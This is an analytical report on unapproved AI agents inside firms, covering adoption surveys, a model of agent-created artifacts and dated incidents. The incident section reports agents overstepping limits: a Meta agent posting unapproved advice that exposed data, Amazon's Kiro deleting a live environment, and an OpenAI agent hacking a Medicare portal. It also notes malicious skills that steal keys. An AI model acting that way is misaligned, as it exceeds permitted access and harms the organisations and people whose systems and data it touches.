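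Exposure can fall even if people keep using the agent. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a copy with the standard settings never appears in these scans. If an owner reads a security warning and closes the open port, that copy drops out of the count but keeps running.

We also can't learn much about firms from the scans. In January at least 30% of the copies were on servers rented from the Chinese company Alibaba, and by March about half were hosted by three Chinese cloud providers. Many of these copies probably belong to hobbyists or start-ups. Some may be employees' private experiments with access to work accounts, which a firm would miss if it scanned only its own internet addresses.

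### Coding agents and MCP servers

Coding agents and MCP servers have spread over a year or two, more slowly than OpenClaw and with much less drama. Their spread may be a better guide to what most firms will face.

A security vendor examined nearly 10,000 developers' computers and found at least one MCP server on 50.8% of them, according to Canale and Soulis. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, so the share went from zero to half in less than two years. The vendor also found servers missing from firms' central inventories, but Canale and Soulis do not report how many. Developers are the most likely employees to install MCP servers, so the share among all staff must be much lower.

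Canale and Soulis cite a study of 128,018 public GitHub projects which estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% already used coding agents. The study counted projects where an agent left a trace, and many of them belong to volunteers with no employer to ask for approval. It is good evidence that coding agents spread quickly among programmers, but it doesn't measure what share of those agents are unapproved.

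Use inside firms has grown at a similar speed. The network-security company Netskope found that in a year Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, went from negligible use to use in 75% of organisations, and OpenAI's, Codex, to use in 58% (Canzanese, 2026, *Beyond Shadow AI*). These are shares of organisations, so they have the same limitation as Token Security's 22%. They also include firms, probably many, that bought the tools for their staff.

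Cyberhaven, a data-security company that monitors its customers' staff, found that the number of active users of Claude Desktop, the application that contains Anthropic's Cowork agent, grew by 1,233% between January and June 2026. Cyberhaven (2026) notes that the growth started from a small base, while use of ChatGPT's desktop app and Microsoft Copilot declined. Some of the increase may therefore be people switching from other products.

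The category as a whole grew much more slowly. Cyberhaven's *The 2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) found that the number of people using agent applications on their computers for work other than coding grew by 43.2%, apparently over the same half-year. At that rate, the number of users would double in about a year. Using Claude Desktop's growth to estimate the growth of agents overall would therefore give a figure that is far too high, and using OpenClaw's could do the same.

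### Why the number of users should level off

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. A few people start, others copy them, and the number of users multiplies for a while. Growth then slows because fewer potential users remain, and it eventually stops at a ceiling. Within a firm, that ceiling can't exceed the number of employees.

The early part of an S-curve looks just like unlimited growth. Suppose 1% of a firm's staff use an agent and the number of users at first doubles every month. After three months, an S-curve that levels off at 100% would have reached 7.5% and unlimited doubling would have reached 8%, a difference nobody could detect in a survey. After six months they would be at 39% and 64%. After nine months the S-curve would be at 84%, while unlimited doubling would require five times as many users as the firm has employees.

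Chat tool use seems to have leveled off already. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report Six-Month Update* (2026) describes it as plateauing between December 2025 and June 2026, and 37.7% of employees at its customers use generative AI services of this kind. The amount of data passing through these services kept rising sharply. So people's total use of a tool can keep growing after the number of users stops growing, and this matters much more with agents.

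### When agents make more tools

Canale and Soulis built a simple model of this problem. It counts unapproved tools instead of users, and it has two versions, one for classic shadow IT and one for agents. In the classic version, the number of unapproved tools next month is

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Sₜ + κAₜ

- Sₜ is the stock of unapproved tools in month t.
- Aₜ is the number of employees using unapproved tools in that month. It can't exceed N, the number of employees.
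- κ (kappa) is the number of new tools each of these employees acquires per month.
- δ (delta) is the retirement rate, the share of the stock that goes out of use each month because the firm removes it or because people abandon it.

The stock levels off at S = κN/δ, where retirements equal new arrivals (δS = κN). For example, if each of 100 employees picks up one new tool every 20 months (κ = 0.05) and 5% of tools disappear each month (δ = 0.05), the stock levels off at 100 tools, or one per employee, with five arriving and five disappearing each month.

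Agents change the equation in two ways. Their users can make things as well as install them, so each user adds ρ (rho) new artifacts a month, and ρ is much larger than κ. An artifact here is anything unapproved that an agent leaves behind, such as a script, an automation or an MCP server. Some artifacts are agents themselves and can create more without a person asking. If φ (phi) is the share of the stock that can do this, and σ (sigma) is the number of new artifacts each of these creates per month, then

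Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

Here Xₜ is the stock of artifacts. The term in brackets, g, is the factor by which the existing stock multiplies each month before people add anything. If σφ is smaller than δ, g is below 1 and the stock still levels off, at ρN/(δ − σφ). If σφ is larger than δ, g is above 1 and the stock grows exponentially. The number of employees then hardly matters, and the stock would keep growing even if they all stopped making new tools.

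Canale and Soulis illustrate this with invented numbers. They assume that each agent user creates one artifact every two months (ρ = 0.5), and their results imply a σφ of 0.10. σφ would be 0.10 if, for example, 20 of 100 artifacts were agents and each agent made one new artifact every two months. The 100 artifacts would then produce 10 more in a month. If the firm retired 5% a month, it would lose 5 and have 105 left, so g = 1.05. At that rate, the stock would double in about 14 months.

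If the firm retires 15% a month instead, g falls to 0.95 and the stock levels off at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 artifacts per employee. The table shows both cases. For simplicity, it assumes everyone uses an unapproved agent from the first month, whereas adoption in the paper is gradual. The stock grows faster than 5% a month at first because employees are still creating most of the new artifacts.

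| Months after start | Artifacts per employee, 5% retired a month | Artifacts per employee, 15% retired a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 24 | 22 | 7.1 |
| 60 | 177 | 9.5 |

The two firms look much alike for the first six months. A firm that waited to see whether its stock was growing explosively before deciding how hard to look for artifacts would lose most of a year.

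The ceiling of 10 is ten times the classic level entirely because ρ is ten times κ, which reflects people making more things when making them is easy. The difference doesn't depend on agents building agents. In the second column of results, the extra 10% retired each month exactly cancels the 10% that the artifacts create, so the stock follows the same path as in a firm where artifacts never reproduce and 5% disappear each month.

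Small changes near the threshold move the ceiling a lot. With σφ at 0.10, retiring 20% of artifacts a month gives a ceiling of 5 per employee, 15% gives 10, and 11% gives 50. The number of users also matters, but only below the threshold. Those ceilings assume that every employee uses an unapproved agent, while polls suggest the share in spring 2026 was closer to 5% than to 100%. At 5%, a firm retiring 15% a month would settle at one artifact for every two employees.

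One real count can be compared with these numbers, though it covers AI tools and probably leaves out most of the scripts and automations they produce. Reco, which sells software for finding unsanctioned AI tools, found an average of 414 of them per 1,000 employees at small companies, or about 0.4 per person, according to a contributed article, *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026). A company with 50 employees would reach that rate with 21 different AI services. The rate is below the model's classic ceiling of one per employee, but this is not evidence for or against the model, because its parameters are invented.

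### What the model leaves out

Canale and Soulis don't argue that any firm is above the threshold today. Their model is linear, so growth is exponential once g is above 1, but they acknowledge that it would be slowed by real limits such as people's attention, computing budgets and the supply of useful tasks. An automation that nobody needs may also stop working when a password changes, which would raise δ.

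Some of the background evidence comes from forecasts. For example, the research firm Gartner predicts that a third of business software applications will include agents by 2028, and that firms will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Both forecasts mostly concern software that firms have approved.

The assumption that a firm retires a fixed share of its artifacts may be too optimistic, because a security team has limited hours. A team that can remove 10 artifacts a month would clear 10% of a stock of 100 but 1% of a stock of 1,000, so δ would fall as the stock grew. A firm could then start below the threshold and cross it without any change in how its agents behave.

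Firms also can't remove artifacts they haven't found. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of its own customers, which found that security teams see roughly a third of the AI in their firms. Suppose 5% of artifacts fall out of use each month on their own. To raise the total monthly removal rate to 15%, a firm that sees only a third of its artifacts must remove 30% of those it sees each month. This works only if each search turns up a different third. If the same two-thirds always stay hidden, and whatever they create is hidden too, the hidden stock keeps growing by 5% a month however thoroughly the firm cleans up the rest.

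### Has anyone measured σ?

The prediction of exponential growth depends on σ, which nobody seems to have measured. Canale and Soulis cite several findings that come close to measuring it. One is an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, which found that the share of usage going to tools that change something, instead of only reading, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Agents are therefore increasingly able to create things, but this doesn't show whether what they create goes on to create more.

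GitHub's coding agent opened more than a million pull requests (proposed code changes) in its first five months. A person presumably assigned most of these tasks, so the figure bears on ρ. More than 1.1 million public projects contain software kits for calling a language model. That figure bears loosely on φ, since agents have to call a model, but most programs that call one only answer questions or produce text.

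OpenClaw is a natural place to look for σ because its agents run all the time and can write and run scripts. In February 2026 a computer science student reported that his agent had made him a dating profile without his explicit direction. The case shows that an agent can create something nobody asked for, but we can't use it to estimate the rate, because it is a single incident and a dating profile can't create anything further.

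The exposure counts give a hint about δ. Taken at face value, the fall from 135,000 to 63,070 copies is a net loss of about 38% a month, far more than the 5% or 15% in the model. Many of those copies had probably only become invisible, so the true figure must be lower. Still, a tool that people install during a craze may disappear quickly, whereas a script that does someone's weekly task may run for years.

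Only the product σφ matters, so a firm would not need to estimate σ and φ separately. It could list its artifacts, count the new ones that other artifacts created in a month without a person asking, and divide that count by the number on the list. If a firm with 200 artifacts found 6 such additions, σφ would be 0.03. If 10 of the 200 had gone out of use in the same month, δ would be 0.05, and the firm would be below the threshold. The hard part is telling who created what, because an agent acts under its user's account and the firm's logs may record its work as the user's.

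## Why do employees go round the approval process?

The insurance analyst could have asked IT for an agent before she installed one. Researchers have studied why people in her position don't ask since the early 2000s, when the unapproved software was more likely to be a home-made database than an AI tool. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 academic publications from 2000 to 2018 and recorded which causes each one discussed. These were the main ones:

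| Cause | Share of publications discussing it |
|---|---|
| Official systems don't do what the work requires | 41% |
| IT and business departments don't understand each other | 41% |
| Employees want to perform well, or copy their colleagues | 30% |
| The IT department responds slowly | 21% |
| New technology is easy to get and use | 21% |
| Employees expect their own solution to cost less | 19% |
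| The firm has no rule, or a weak one | 12% |
| Employees don't know the rules or the consequences | 8% |

The percentages show what researchers wrote about, which may differ from why employees bypass approval. Nearly 60% of the publications were qualitative, mostly case studies and interviews, and only five used an experiment. Interviewees may also find it easier to blame a slow IT department than to admit ignoring a rule.

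### Missing tools and limited tools

The simplest explanation for unapproved AI use is that employers don't supply AI tools. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports on a nationally representative New York Fed survey from November 2025. Among employed respondents, 37% said their workplace didn't offer AI tools and another 11% said their employer prohibited them, so almost half had no approved tool. Only 15.9% said their employer offered AI training, although 38% considered it important.

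Many people therefore have a reason to bring their own tool, but the survey doesn't show that they do. It found that 39% had used AI in their job in the past year, and in principle all of them could work for the other 52% of employers.

Resume Now's May 2026 survey comes closer to an answer because it also asked workers about tools they had found themselves. 28% said their employer provided no AI tools and 14% said it didn't allow them, a total of 42%. But 76% had used a tool they found and signed up for to do their work. The two figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of workers must have used such a tool even though their employer didn't provide or didn't allow AI tools. The 76% may be too high, though, because it is well above the 50% of employed Americans who told Gallup that they use AI at work at all. If the true figure were 50%, the two groups might not overlap.

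Lenovo, which sells computers and security services for them, surveyed 6,000 employees of large firms in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026. More than 70% of the employees used AI every week, and "up to one third" operated beyond IT's oversight, which doesn't match the title of Lenovo's press release, *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled*. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* gives the range as one-fifth to one-third. According to Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, 22% of the AI users had no tools from their employer and 31% had no formal training. Those shares are so close to the ends of the range that Lenovo may have counted a lack of tools or training as a lack of oversight. If so, the range measures a possible cause of shadow AI and is weak evidence of how common it is.

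Supplying a tool doesn't solve the problem if employees find it too limited. PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) gives details of the survey behind the result on tools "not allowed" at work. In April 2026, Wakefield Research questioned 1,250 office staff outside IT in Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, all at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Of these, 44% had used AI to work around the limits of tools their company had approved. Rule-breaking was also more common among AI users at companies with 1,500 or more employees (72%) than at smaller ones (60%), even though larger firms are more likely to have adopted AI, but larger firms may also have more rules.

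Klotz and colleagues cite an older study by Haag and others in which people who used shadow systems and people who didn't rated the official system as equally useful. Haag's team concluded that improving the official system would probably not stop people from using shadow systems. Some employees seem to choose an outside tool because they like it more, even when they have no particular complaint about the official one.

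Employees may go round the approval process because they already know from private use what AI tools can do. Almost nine in ten of PagerDuty's AI users had used an AI tool in their private life before using one at work. Bryan McGowan of the consultancy KPMG said in an interview published by the Cloud Security Alliance that employees often choose unauthorised tools because they are faster and easier. A 2025 KPMG survey found that nearly half of American workers were using AI in unauthorised ways.

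None of these surveys asked how long people had waited for approval, so there is little evidence specific to AI on whether slow IT departments are to blame. PagerDuty found that 39% of respondents would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk being told they can't. A faster approval process would help people who dislike waiting but not those who expect to be refused.

### Tools that cost almost nothing to get

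A department that wanted new software once had to buy it, install it and probably ask somebody in IT to keep it running. *Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) describes how cloud services changed this by letting employees use software over the internet, free or for a small fee, from whatever laptop or phone they had. Firms lost the natural chance to notice new software when a department bought it.

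Much of the unapproved software in one organisation was ordinary. *Shadow IT – A view from behind the curtain* (Silic and Back, 2014) examined a database of this software and found that the most common kinds were content apps, small utilities and "greynet" programs, which users install themselves and which can get past network controls.

An agent is as easy to get as these were, but it can do much more once its user connects it to a mailbox or another work system. BlackFog (2026), a company that sells software to prevent data theft, had Sapio Research survey 2,000 employees in November 2025, half in the United Kingdom and half in the United States, at organisations with more than 500 staff. Of these, 51% said they had connected AI tools to other work systems or apps without the IT department's approval or oversight. Far fewer would be using agents, since linking a chatbot to a calendar would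 also count, but many employees have already given an AI tool the kind of access that an agent needs.

Employees also feel competent to decide which AI tools to use. In PagerDuty's survey, 72% thought they understood how to use AI for their own job better than the team responsible for AI at their company. They may often be right about their job, but that doesn't mean they know what data a connector can read.

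### Rules that people don't know or misread

Employees' ignorance of the rules may account for much of the rule-breaking, though only 8% of the publications in the review discuss it. Klotz and colleagues cite a study in which 80% of the employees who violated IT standards didn't know they were doing so. Silic and Back found that four of the nine organisations they asked had no policy on shadow IT.

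AI rules seem no better known. In a survey by WalkMe, which sells software that guides employees through other software, 78% of executives wanted to discipline shadow AI use, but only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy, and 34% didn't know which tools their employer had approved (Fortune, 2026).

A written policy still leaves room for unapproved use, because people interpret it in their own favour. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, collected AI policies that clients had written for freelancers and asked 100 other freelancers what each policy allowed. The freelancers consistently misread them, most of all when the policy permitted AI for some tasks. For example, many considered drafting an email a minor task, while clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. Where a client had no policy, some freelancers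 took a tight deadline as permission, and one assumed that a client who didn't mention AI had given "a silent 'yes'".

Employees may have more guidance than freelancers, who have no IT department or staff handbook. But the analyst's firm could make the same mistake by approving AI "for routine administrative tasks", since she would say that her Monday spreadsheet counts as one.

### Excuses and sanctions

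Some employees knowingly break the rule and give themselves reasons why it isn't wrong, which criminologists call neutralisation. Silic, Barlow and Back (2017), in *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence*, surveyed employees of four organisations and examined both their intentions to use shadow IT and their actual use. One excuse, the "metaphor of the ledger", predicted both. It treats good conduct as credit that a person can spend. An analyst might feel that years of clearing claims faster than anyone else have earned her one unapproved app.

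In BlackFog's survey, 63% of respondents thought it was acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if the company provided no approved option, and 60% thought unsanctioned tools were worth the security risks if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. About a fifth (21%) believed their employer would "turn a blind eye" as long as the work was done on time.

The evidence that sanctions deter people is weak. Silic and colleagues found that deterrence influenced how much shame employees felt, but this doesn't show that it changed what they did. *Understanding Shadow IT usage intention*, a survey of people recruited mainly through LinkedIn, found that sanctions had no influence on whether respondents intended to use shadow IT. Their intentions depended on whether they expected it to improve their work, how easy it would be to use, and what the people around them thought. The survey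 measured only intentions, and sanctions can do little to deter people who don't expect to be caught, so we can't tell from these results what would happen at a firm that reliably found unapproved tools.

Among the PagerDuty respondents who had used AI against what they believed was policy, 48% had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action, and 53% had received informal feedback. PagerDuty didn't report whether these respondents stopped using AI in this way.

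### Why people keep quiet about it

An employee can go round the approval process openly. If the analyst tells everyone about her agent, the firm could find it within days by asking her team. If she hides it, the firm takes longer to find it, and the agent reads the claims mailbox unsupervised on more Mondays. The reasons employees hide their agents therefore need separate attention from the reasons they skip approval.

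PagerDuty asked workers who use AI why they might hide it. The most common reason was avoiding scrutiny from managers or leadership (33%), followed by restrictive company policies (30%), judgement from co-workers (30%) and uncertainty about whether their use was allowed (29%). A further question of concealment did not arise for the 29% who said they wouldn't hide it. Fear of breaking a rule is therefore only one of several reasons, and employees may hide even tools that the firm permits.

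An experiment shows that concern about appearances changes what people do. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories. For each of 50 images, a worker chose a category, saw an AI recommendation, and could switch if the two differed. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10, and an HR specialist's scores would help decide who got a second job at $20.

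Almog then randomly varied what the specialist could see. One group learned that the specialist would see only how many final answers were correct. The others learned that the specialist would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate a worker would be at the same task next time.

A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own. If she expects the evaluator to penalise switching, that threshold falls to 85% − λ in Almog's model, where λ (lambda) is the penalty in percentage points of accuracy. With a λ of 10 points, a worker who is 80% sure would keep her answer and give up five points of expected accuracy on that image.

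The workers behaved as the model predicts. Those whose use of AI was private switched on 30.5% of images, compared with 26.2% for those whose use was visible, a fall of about 14%. On images where the AI disagreed with them, the rate fell from 64% to 56%. Final accuracy was also lower when use was visible, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Almog told some workers in the visible group that the specialist had assurances about their good record on the platform, but this made no difference.

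The workers' fear was reasonable. Almog later rehired some of them to score other workers' profiles, with a bonus that depended on the accuracy of a worker they rated. They still marked people down for relying on AI. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

Workers in Almog's experiment couldn't hide their AI use, so the only way to look less dependent on AI was to use it less. The employer also provided the AI. An employee with a private subscription could instead keep using the tool and say nothing. The experiment doesn't measure how many people would do that, and 30 minutes of sorting images differs greatly from a permanent job. Almog argues that the effect may be larger in ordinary jobs, where it is less clear what evaluators want, but accepts that people may worry less once an employer knows them well.

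People sometimes conceal their use of AI without deciding to. Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers most commonly mentioned AI only if the client asked. Nearly two-thirds believed that clients could usually tell anyway, but clients rated their own ability to detect AI at about the middle of a five-point scale. The same misunderstanding could keep an agent hidden inside a firm. An analyst may assume that IT can see everything on her work laptop and that somebody would have objected by now.

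### Managers who prefer speed

Many of the managers who might be expected to stop unapproved use have the same motives as their staff, and more freedom to act on them. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and C-level executives and 66% of directors and senior vice presidents believed speed was more important than privacy or security, compared with 37% of people in administrative roles and 38% of junior executives. BlackFog didn't publish how many of the 2,000 respondents were at the top level, but even if there were only 100, the margin of error would be about nine points, far less than the 32-point gap between them and administrative staff.

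Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, later repeated the 69%, 66% and 37% figures in *The Shadow AI Behavior Report* (2026). The report does not name BlackFog, so they are easy to mistake for the results of a second survey.

A separate survey points the same way. The IT company TrustedTech found that 62% of senior leaders used shadow AI, twice the 31% among employees who don't make decisions, according to TechRadar's *Could your CEO be the weakest link*. Part of that gap is probably because leaders use more AI of every kind. In the New York Fed's survey, use of AI at work rose from 15.9% of people earning under $50,000 to 66.3% of those earning over $200,000. Leaders' heavier use can't fully explain BlackFog's result, though, because that result concerns what people think is more important.

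In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed that leaders at their company had different AI rules or were treated differently under the same rules, as did 78% of senior leaders. The survey also found that 87% believed leaders trusted employees to decide which AI tools were best. Somebody who believes both has little reason to fill in an approval form. Other people's opinions had a considerable influence on intentions to use shadow IT, so a manager who openly uses an unapproved agent may do more to spread such agents than any written rule can do to stop them.

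Unapproved agents can also be harder for IT to discover because some managers have a reason not to report them. A manager may like getting the spreadsheet that an analyst's agent produces by nine, or may run a similar agent.

### What a ban can and cannot reach

A ban can work on employees who don't know the rule. If a third of workers can't name the approved tools, a short list of what is and isn't allowed would change some behaviour. Help Net Security reports that 70% of Lenovo's respondents would find stricter policies on AI use reassuring.

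A firm can also make banned tools harder to get by blocking them technically. This should put off some casual users, since effort did matter in the research on intentions. But half of PagerDuty's respondents had already used AI to complete work on a personal device, which such blocks don't reach.

Banning or blocking an agent does not give an analyst another way to produce her spreadsheet. If employees use an agent because the official tool is missing or worse, because their deadlines were set on the assumption that they have one, or because their manager wants the result, a ban does not change that. Whether an approved agent would satisfy employees depends on how good it is and how soon they can have it.

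In TrustedTech's survey, 22% of employees and 28% of senior decision-makers said they would keep using AI tools despite a ban or disciplinary action. Teramind gives a figure of 48%, but doesn't provide the sample or the wording of the question. Answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable, since sounding defiant in a survey has no consequences. But TrustedTech's 22% is a share of all employees, including those who don't use AI, so the share of current users who would continue is probably higher.

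Klotz and colleagues conclude that banning shadow IT completely is not a reasonable policy in general, although it may be for critical processes and highly regulated businesses. Restrictive policies can also lead employees to hide their AI use, and 30% of AI users in PagerDuty's survey cited them as a reason for doing so. A firm that bans agents could therefore have fewer of them but take longer to find those that remain.

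## What has gone wrong, and how long before anyone in charge knew?

A hidden agent can work for months without giving anyone a reason to ask about it. Cases usually become public through the law, a reporter or the injured party after something has broken or leaked. We can't tell from these cases how often unapproved agents cause harm, but many include dates.

The table gives the delays in seven cases from 2025 and 2026. Two involve agents that AI developers were testing or training.

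| Case | Had the firm approved the tool? | Event to discovery | Event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Bank: customer data in an AI application | No | Not published | Not published, but 6 days after discovery |
| Vercel: break-in through an employee's AI tool | The employee signed up alone | Not published | 19 to 49 days |
| New South Wales: applicants' data in ChatGPT | Apparently not | Not published | 208 days |
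| Meta: wrong advice from an agent | Yes | Probably under 2 hours | Within about two weeks |
| Amazon Web Services: 13-hour outage | Yes | Probably hours at most | About two months |
| OpenAI: agent in a Medicare portal | Yes, for internal use | At most 54 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic: false police tip | Yes, for a test | Not published | 83 days |

None of these firms appears to have published the date on which its board heard.

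### Tools that nobody approved

An "unauthorized artificial intelligence-based software application" handled customer information at Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, according to its parent company CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The data included names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The bank became aware of the internal incident on 5 May. The company judged it material, meaning important to investors, on 7 May and filed the report on 11 May. The chief executive signed the report, so top management knew within six days of the discovery.

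US rules give a listed company four business days to report a cyber incident after judging it material, and CB Financial Services took two. But the deadline doesn't limit how long an application can be in use before anyone notices, and the company did not say when the incident happened or mention an employee. The law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) wrote that a bank employee was "presumably" responsible, which is likely but unconfirmed. The application could have been an agent or an ordinary chatbot.

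A public body took much longer to disclose a similar incident. According to the AI Incident Database, data about applicants to a housing programme in New South Wales went into ChatGPT in March 2025. On 6 October, the state's Reconstruction Authority disclosed this to the public and the privacy commissioner, and issued guidance restricting unauthorised AI platforms.

The break-in at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, is the clearest case involving an agent product. In June 2025 the start-up Context.ai released a consumer service whose agents could write documents and act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. This gave the service a token, which lets an outside app into an account without the password.

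Around February 2026, malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer, according to a timeline by the security company Trend Micro. In March the attacker entered Context.ai's systems, copied users' tokens and used one to open the Vercel employee's Google account. Vercel (2026) reported that the attacker then reached its internal systems and decrypted some settings stored there by customers, which can include passwords and access keys.

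Context.ai noticed the break-in to its own systems in March, shut down the consumer product and warned one customer. It learned only on 19 April, from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken tokens too. Vercel published its findings on the attack's origin that day and closed the incident on 16 October, 180 days later, but did not say when it first noticed the intruder. If the employee signed up when the service launched, the connection could have existed for ten months before it became public.

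Vercel has not said whether its rules forbade the service, and its settings seem to have let employees grant these permissions, so the service may be one of the tools that no rule mentions. Vercel could also have found the connection before the attack by checking whether its own staff had connected the app, as it later advised administrators elsewhere to do.

Add-ons for OpenClaw, called "skills", carry a similar risk. They are packages of instructions and code that strangers publish in a public directory. In early 2026, security researchers found skills there that posed as useful tools and stole passwords and access keys. An employee who installs a malicious skill may give its author access to whatever the agent can reach, and deleting the agent afterwards does not cancel a stolen key. No employer seems to have published a dated account of such a theft, so nobody can say how long employers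 usually take to discover one.

### IBM's $670,000

The best-known estimate of what shadow AI costs comes from IBM, which sells security software. According to IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), a high level of shadow AI "added an extra USD 670,000 to the global average breach cost". The full study, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), gives that average as $4.44 million.

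The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data from 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. It estimated the cost of each breach by adding up the expense of detecting it, notifying people and responding, plus the business lost. The $670,000 is the difference between the average for organisations with a lot of shadow AI and the average for those with little or none. The two groups may differ in other ways, so "added" is too strong a word for that difference.

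Differences in firm size could make shadow AI appear to raise the cost of breaches. Suppose a breach costs a large firm $6 million and a small firm $3 million, whether or not staff use unapproved AI. If 60% of the firms with a lot of shadow AI are large, their average is $4.8 million. If 40% of the other firms are large, their average is $4.2 million. The $600,000 gap comes entirely from firm size. Weak security in general could have the same effect, since a firm that overlooks unapproved AI tools may also be slow to notice intruders.

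The comparison also covers breaches that had nothing to do with AI. If a bank's staff use many unapproved chatbots and a criminal then breaks in through an old server, the whole cost of the breach counts towards the average for firms with a lot of shadow AI. Because every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, the figure can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely.

Another of IBM's 2025 results has a similar weakness. Among organisations that had an AI-related security incident, 97% said they lacked proper AI access controls. Without the same figure for organisations that had no incident, we can't tell whether such controls help. If 95% of those organisations also lacked them, the 97% would be very weak evidence that controls prevent incidents.

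IBM's latest data breach study, published on 29 July 2026, puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). That is 12% more than a year earlier and the highest figure in the study's 21 editions (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that 43% of security incidents involved shadow AI, more than double the previous share, and that the average cost of those breaches also rose. More than two-thirds of organisations had no governance processes to limit shadow AI.

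An incident can involve shadow AI without shadow AI having caused it, and investigators may be finding more of it because they now look for it. The 602 organisations were breached between March 2025 and February 2026, so the data end only weeks after OpenClaw became popular and are probably of little use for judging agents. IBM's headline result is that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled" and cost about $6 million on average, but this refers to attackers' use of AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware, rather than to employees' tools.

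### Approved agents that caused trouble

A Meta engineer asked an internal agent, which the company had approved, to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the agent should have shown its answer only to the engineer, but also posted the answer on the forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, Meta staff could open company and user data that they were not authorised to see.

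Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. The public learned of it from a press report, Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which a Meta spokesperson confirmed. Meta told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson said that the agent only posted text, that a disclaimer identified it as a bot, and that more checks by the person who acted on the advice would have prevented the problem. The Verge countered that a human expert might have tested the advice before sharing it. No check stopped the wrong advice from leading to a change that exposed data.

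In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, gave Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, access to change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, whose report The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* summarises. This interrupted Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, for 13 hours. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) places the interruption in one region of mainland China.

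Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The Decoder reports that Amazon told the Financial Times the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". This explanation and the newspaper's can both be true, because the excess permissions made the deletion possible and the agent decided to delete. Amazon's explanation does not address whether a person with the same permissions would have made that decision.

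AWS must have known of the outage quickly, and it wrote an internal report on the cause. It never published the report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The public learned of the outage in February 2026 from four unnamed people. The Financial Times also described a second outage involving AI tools, but Amazon called the claim that the second outage affected AWS "entirely false".

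In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week, including a six-hour one that stopped customers from checking out. Internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information. If so, that incident resembles Meta's case more than the December outage, because a person made the harmful change.

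### Long delays at the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic run many agents and can record what those agents do, so the two companies should be among the quickest to notice a problem. In two cases, months passed before they told the organisations affected.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

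The public learned of the incident after 97 days. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so discovery took at most 54 days. OpenAI then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia on 10 September. The government took another 14 days to confirm the problem, pass it upwards and announce it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the announcement on 24 September.

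Ordinary office delays took up some of the last two weeks. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. After the weekend, the agency's chief information security officer gave other technology executives an early warning, and his team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

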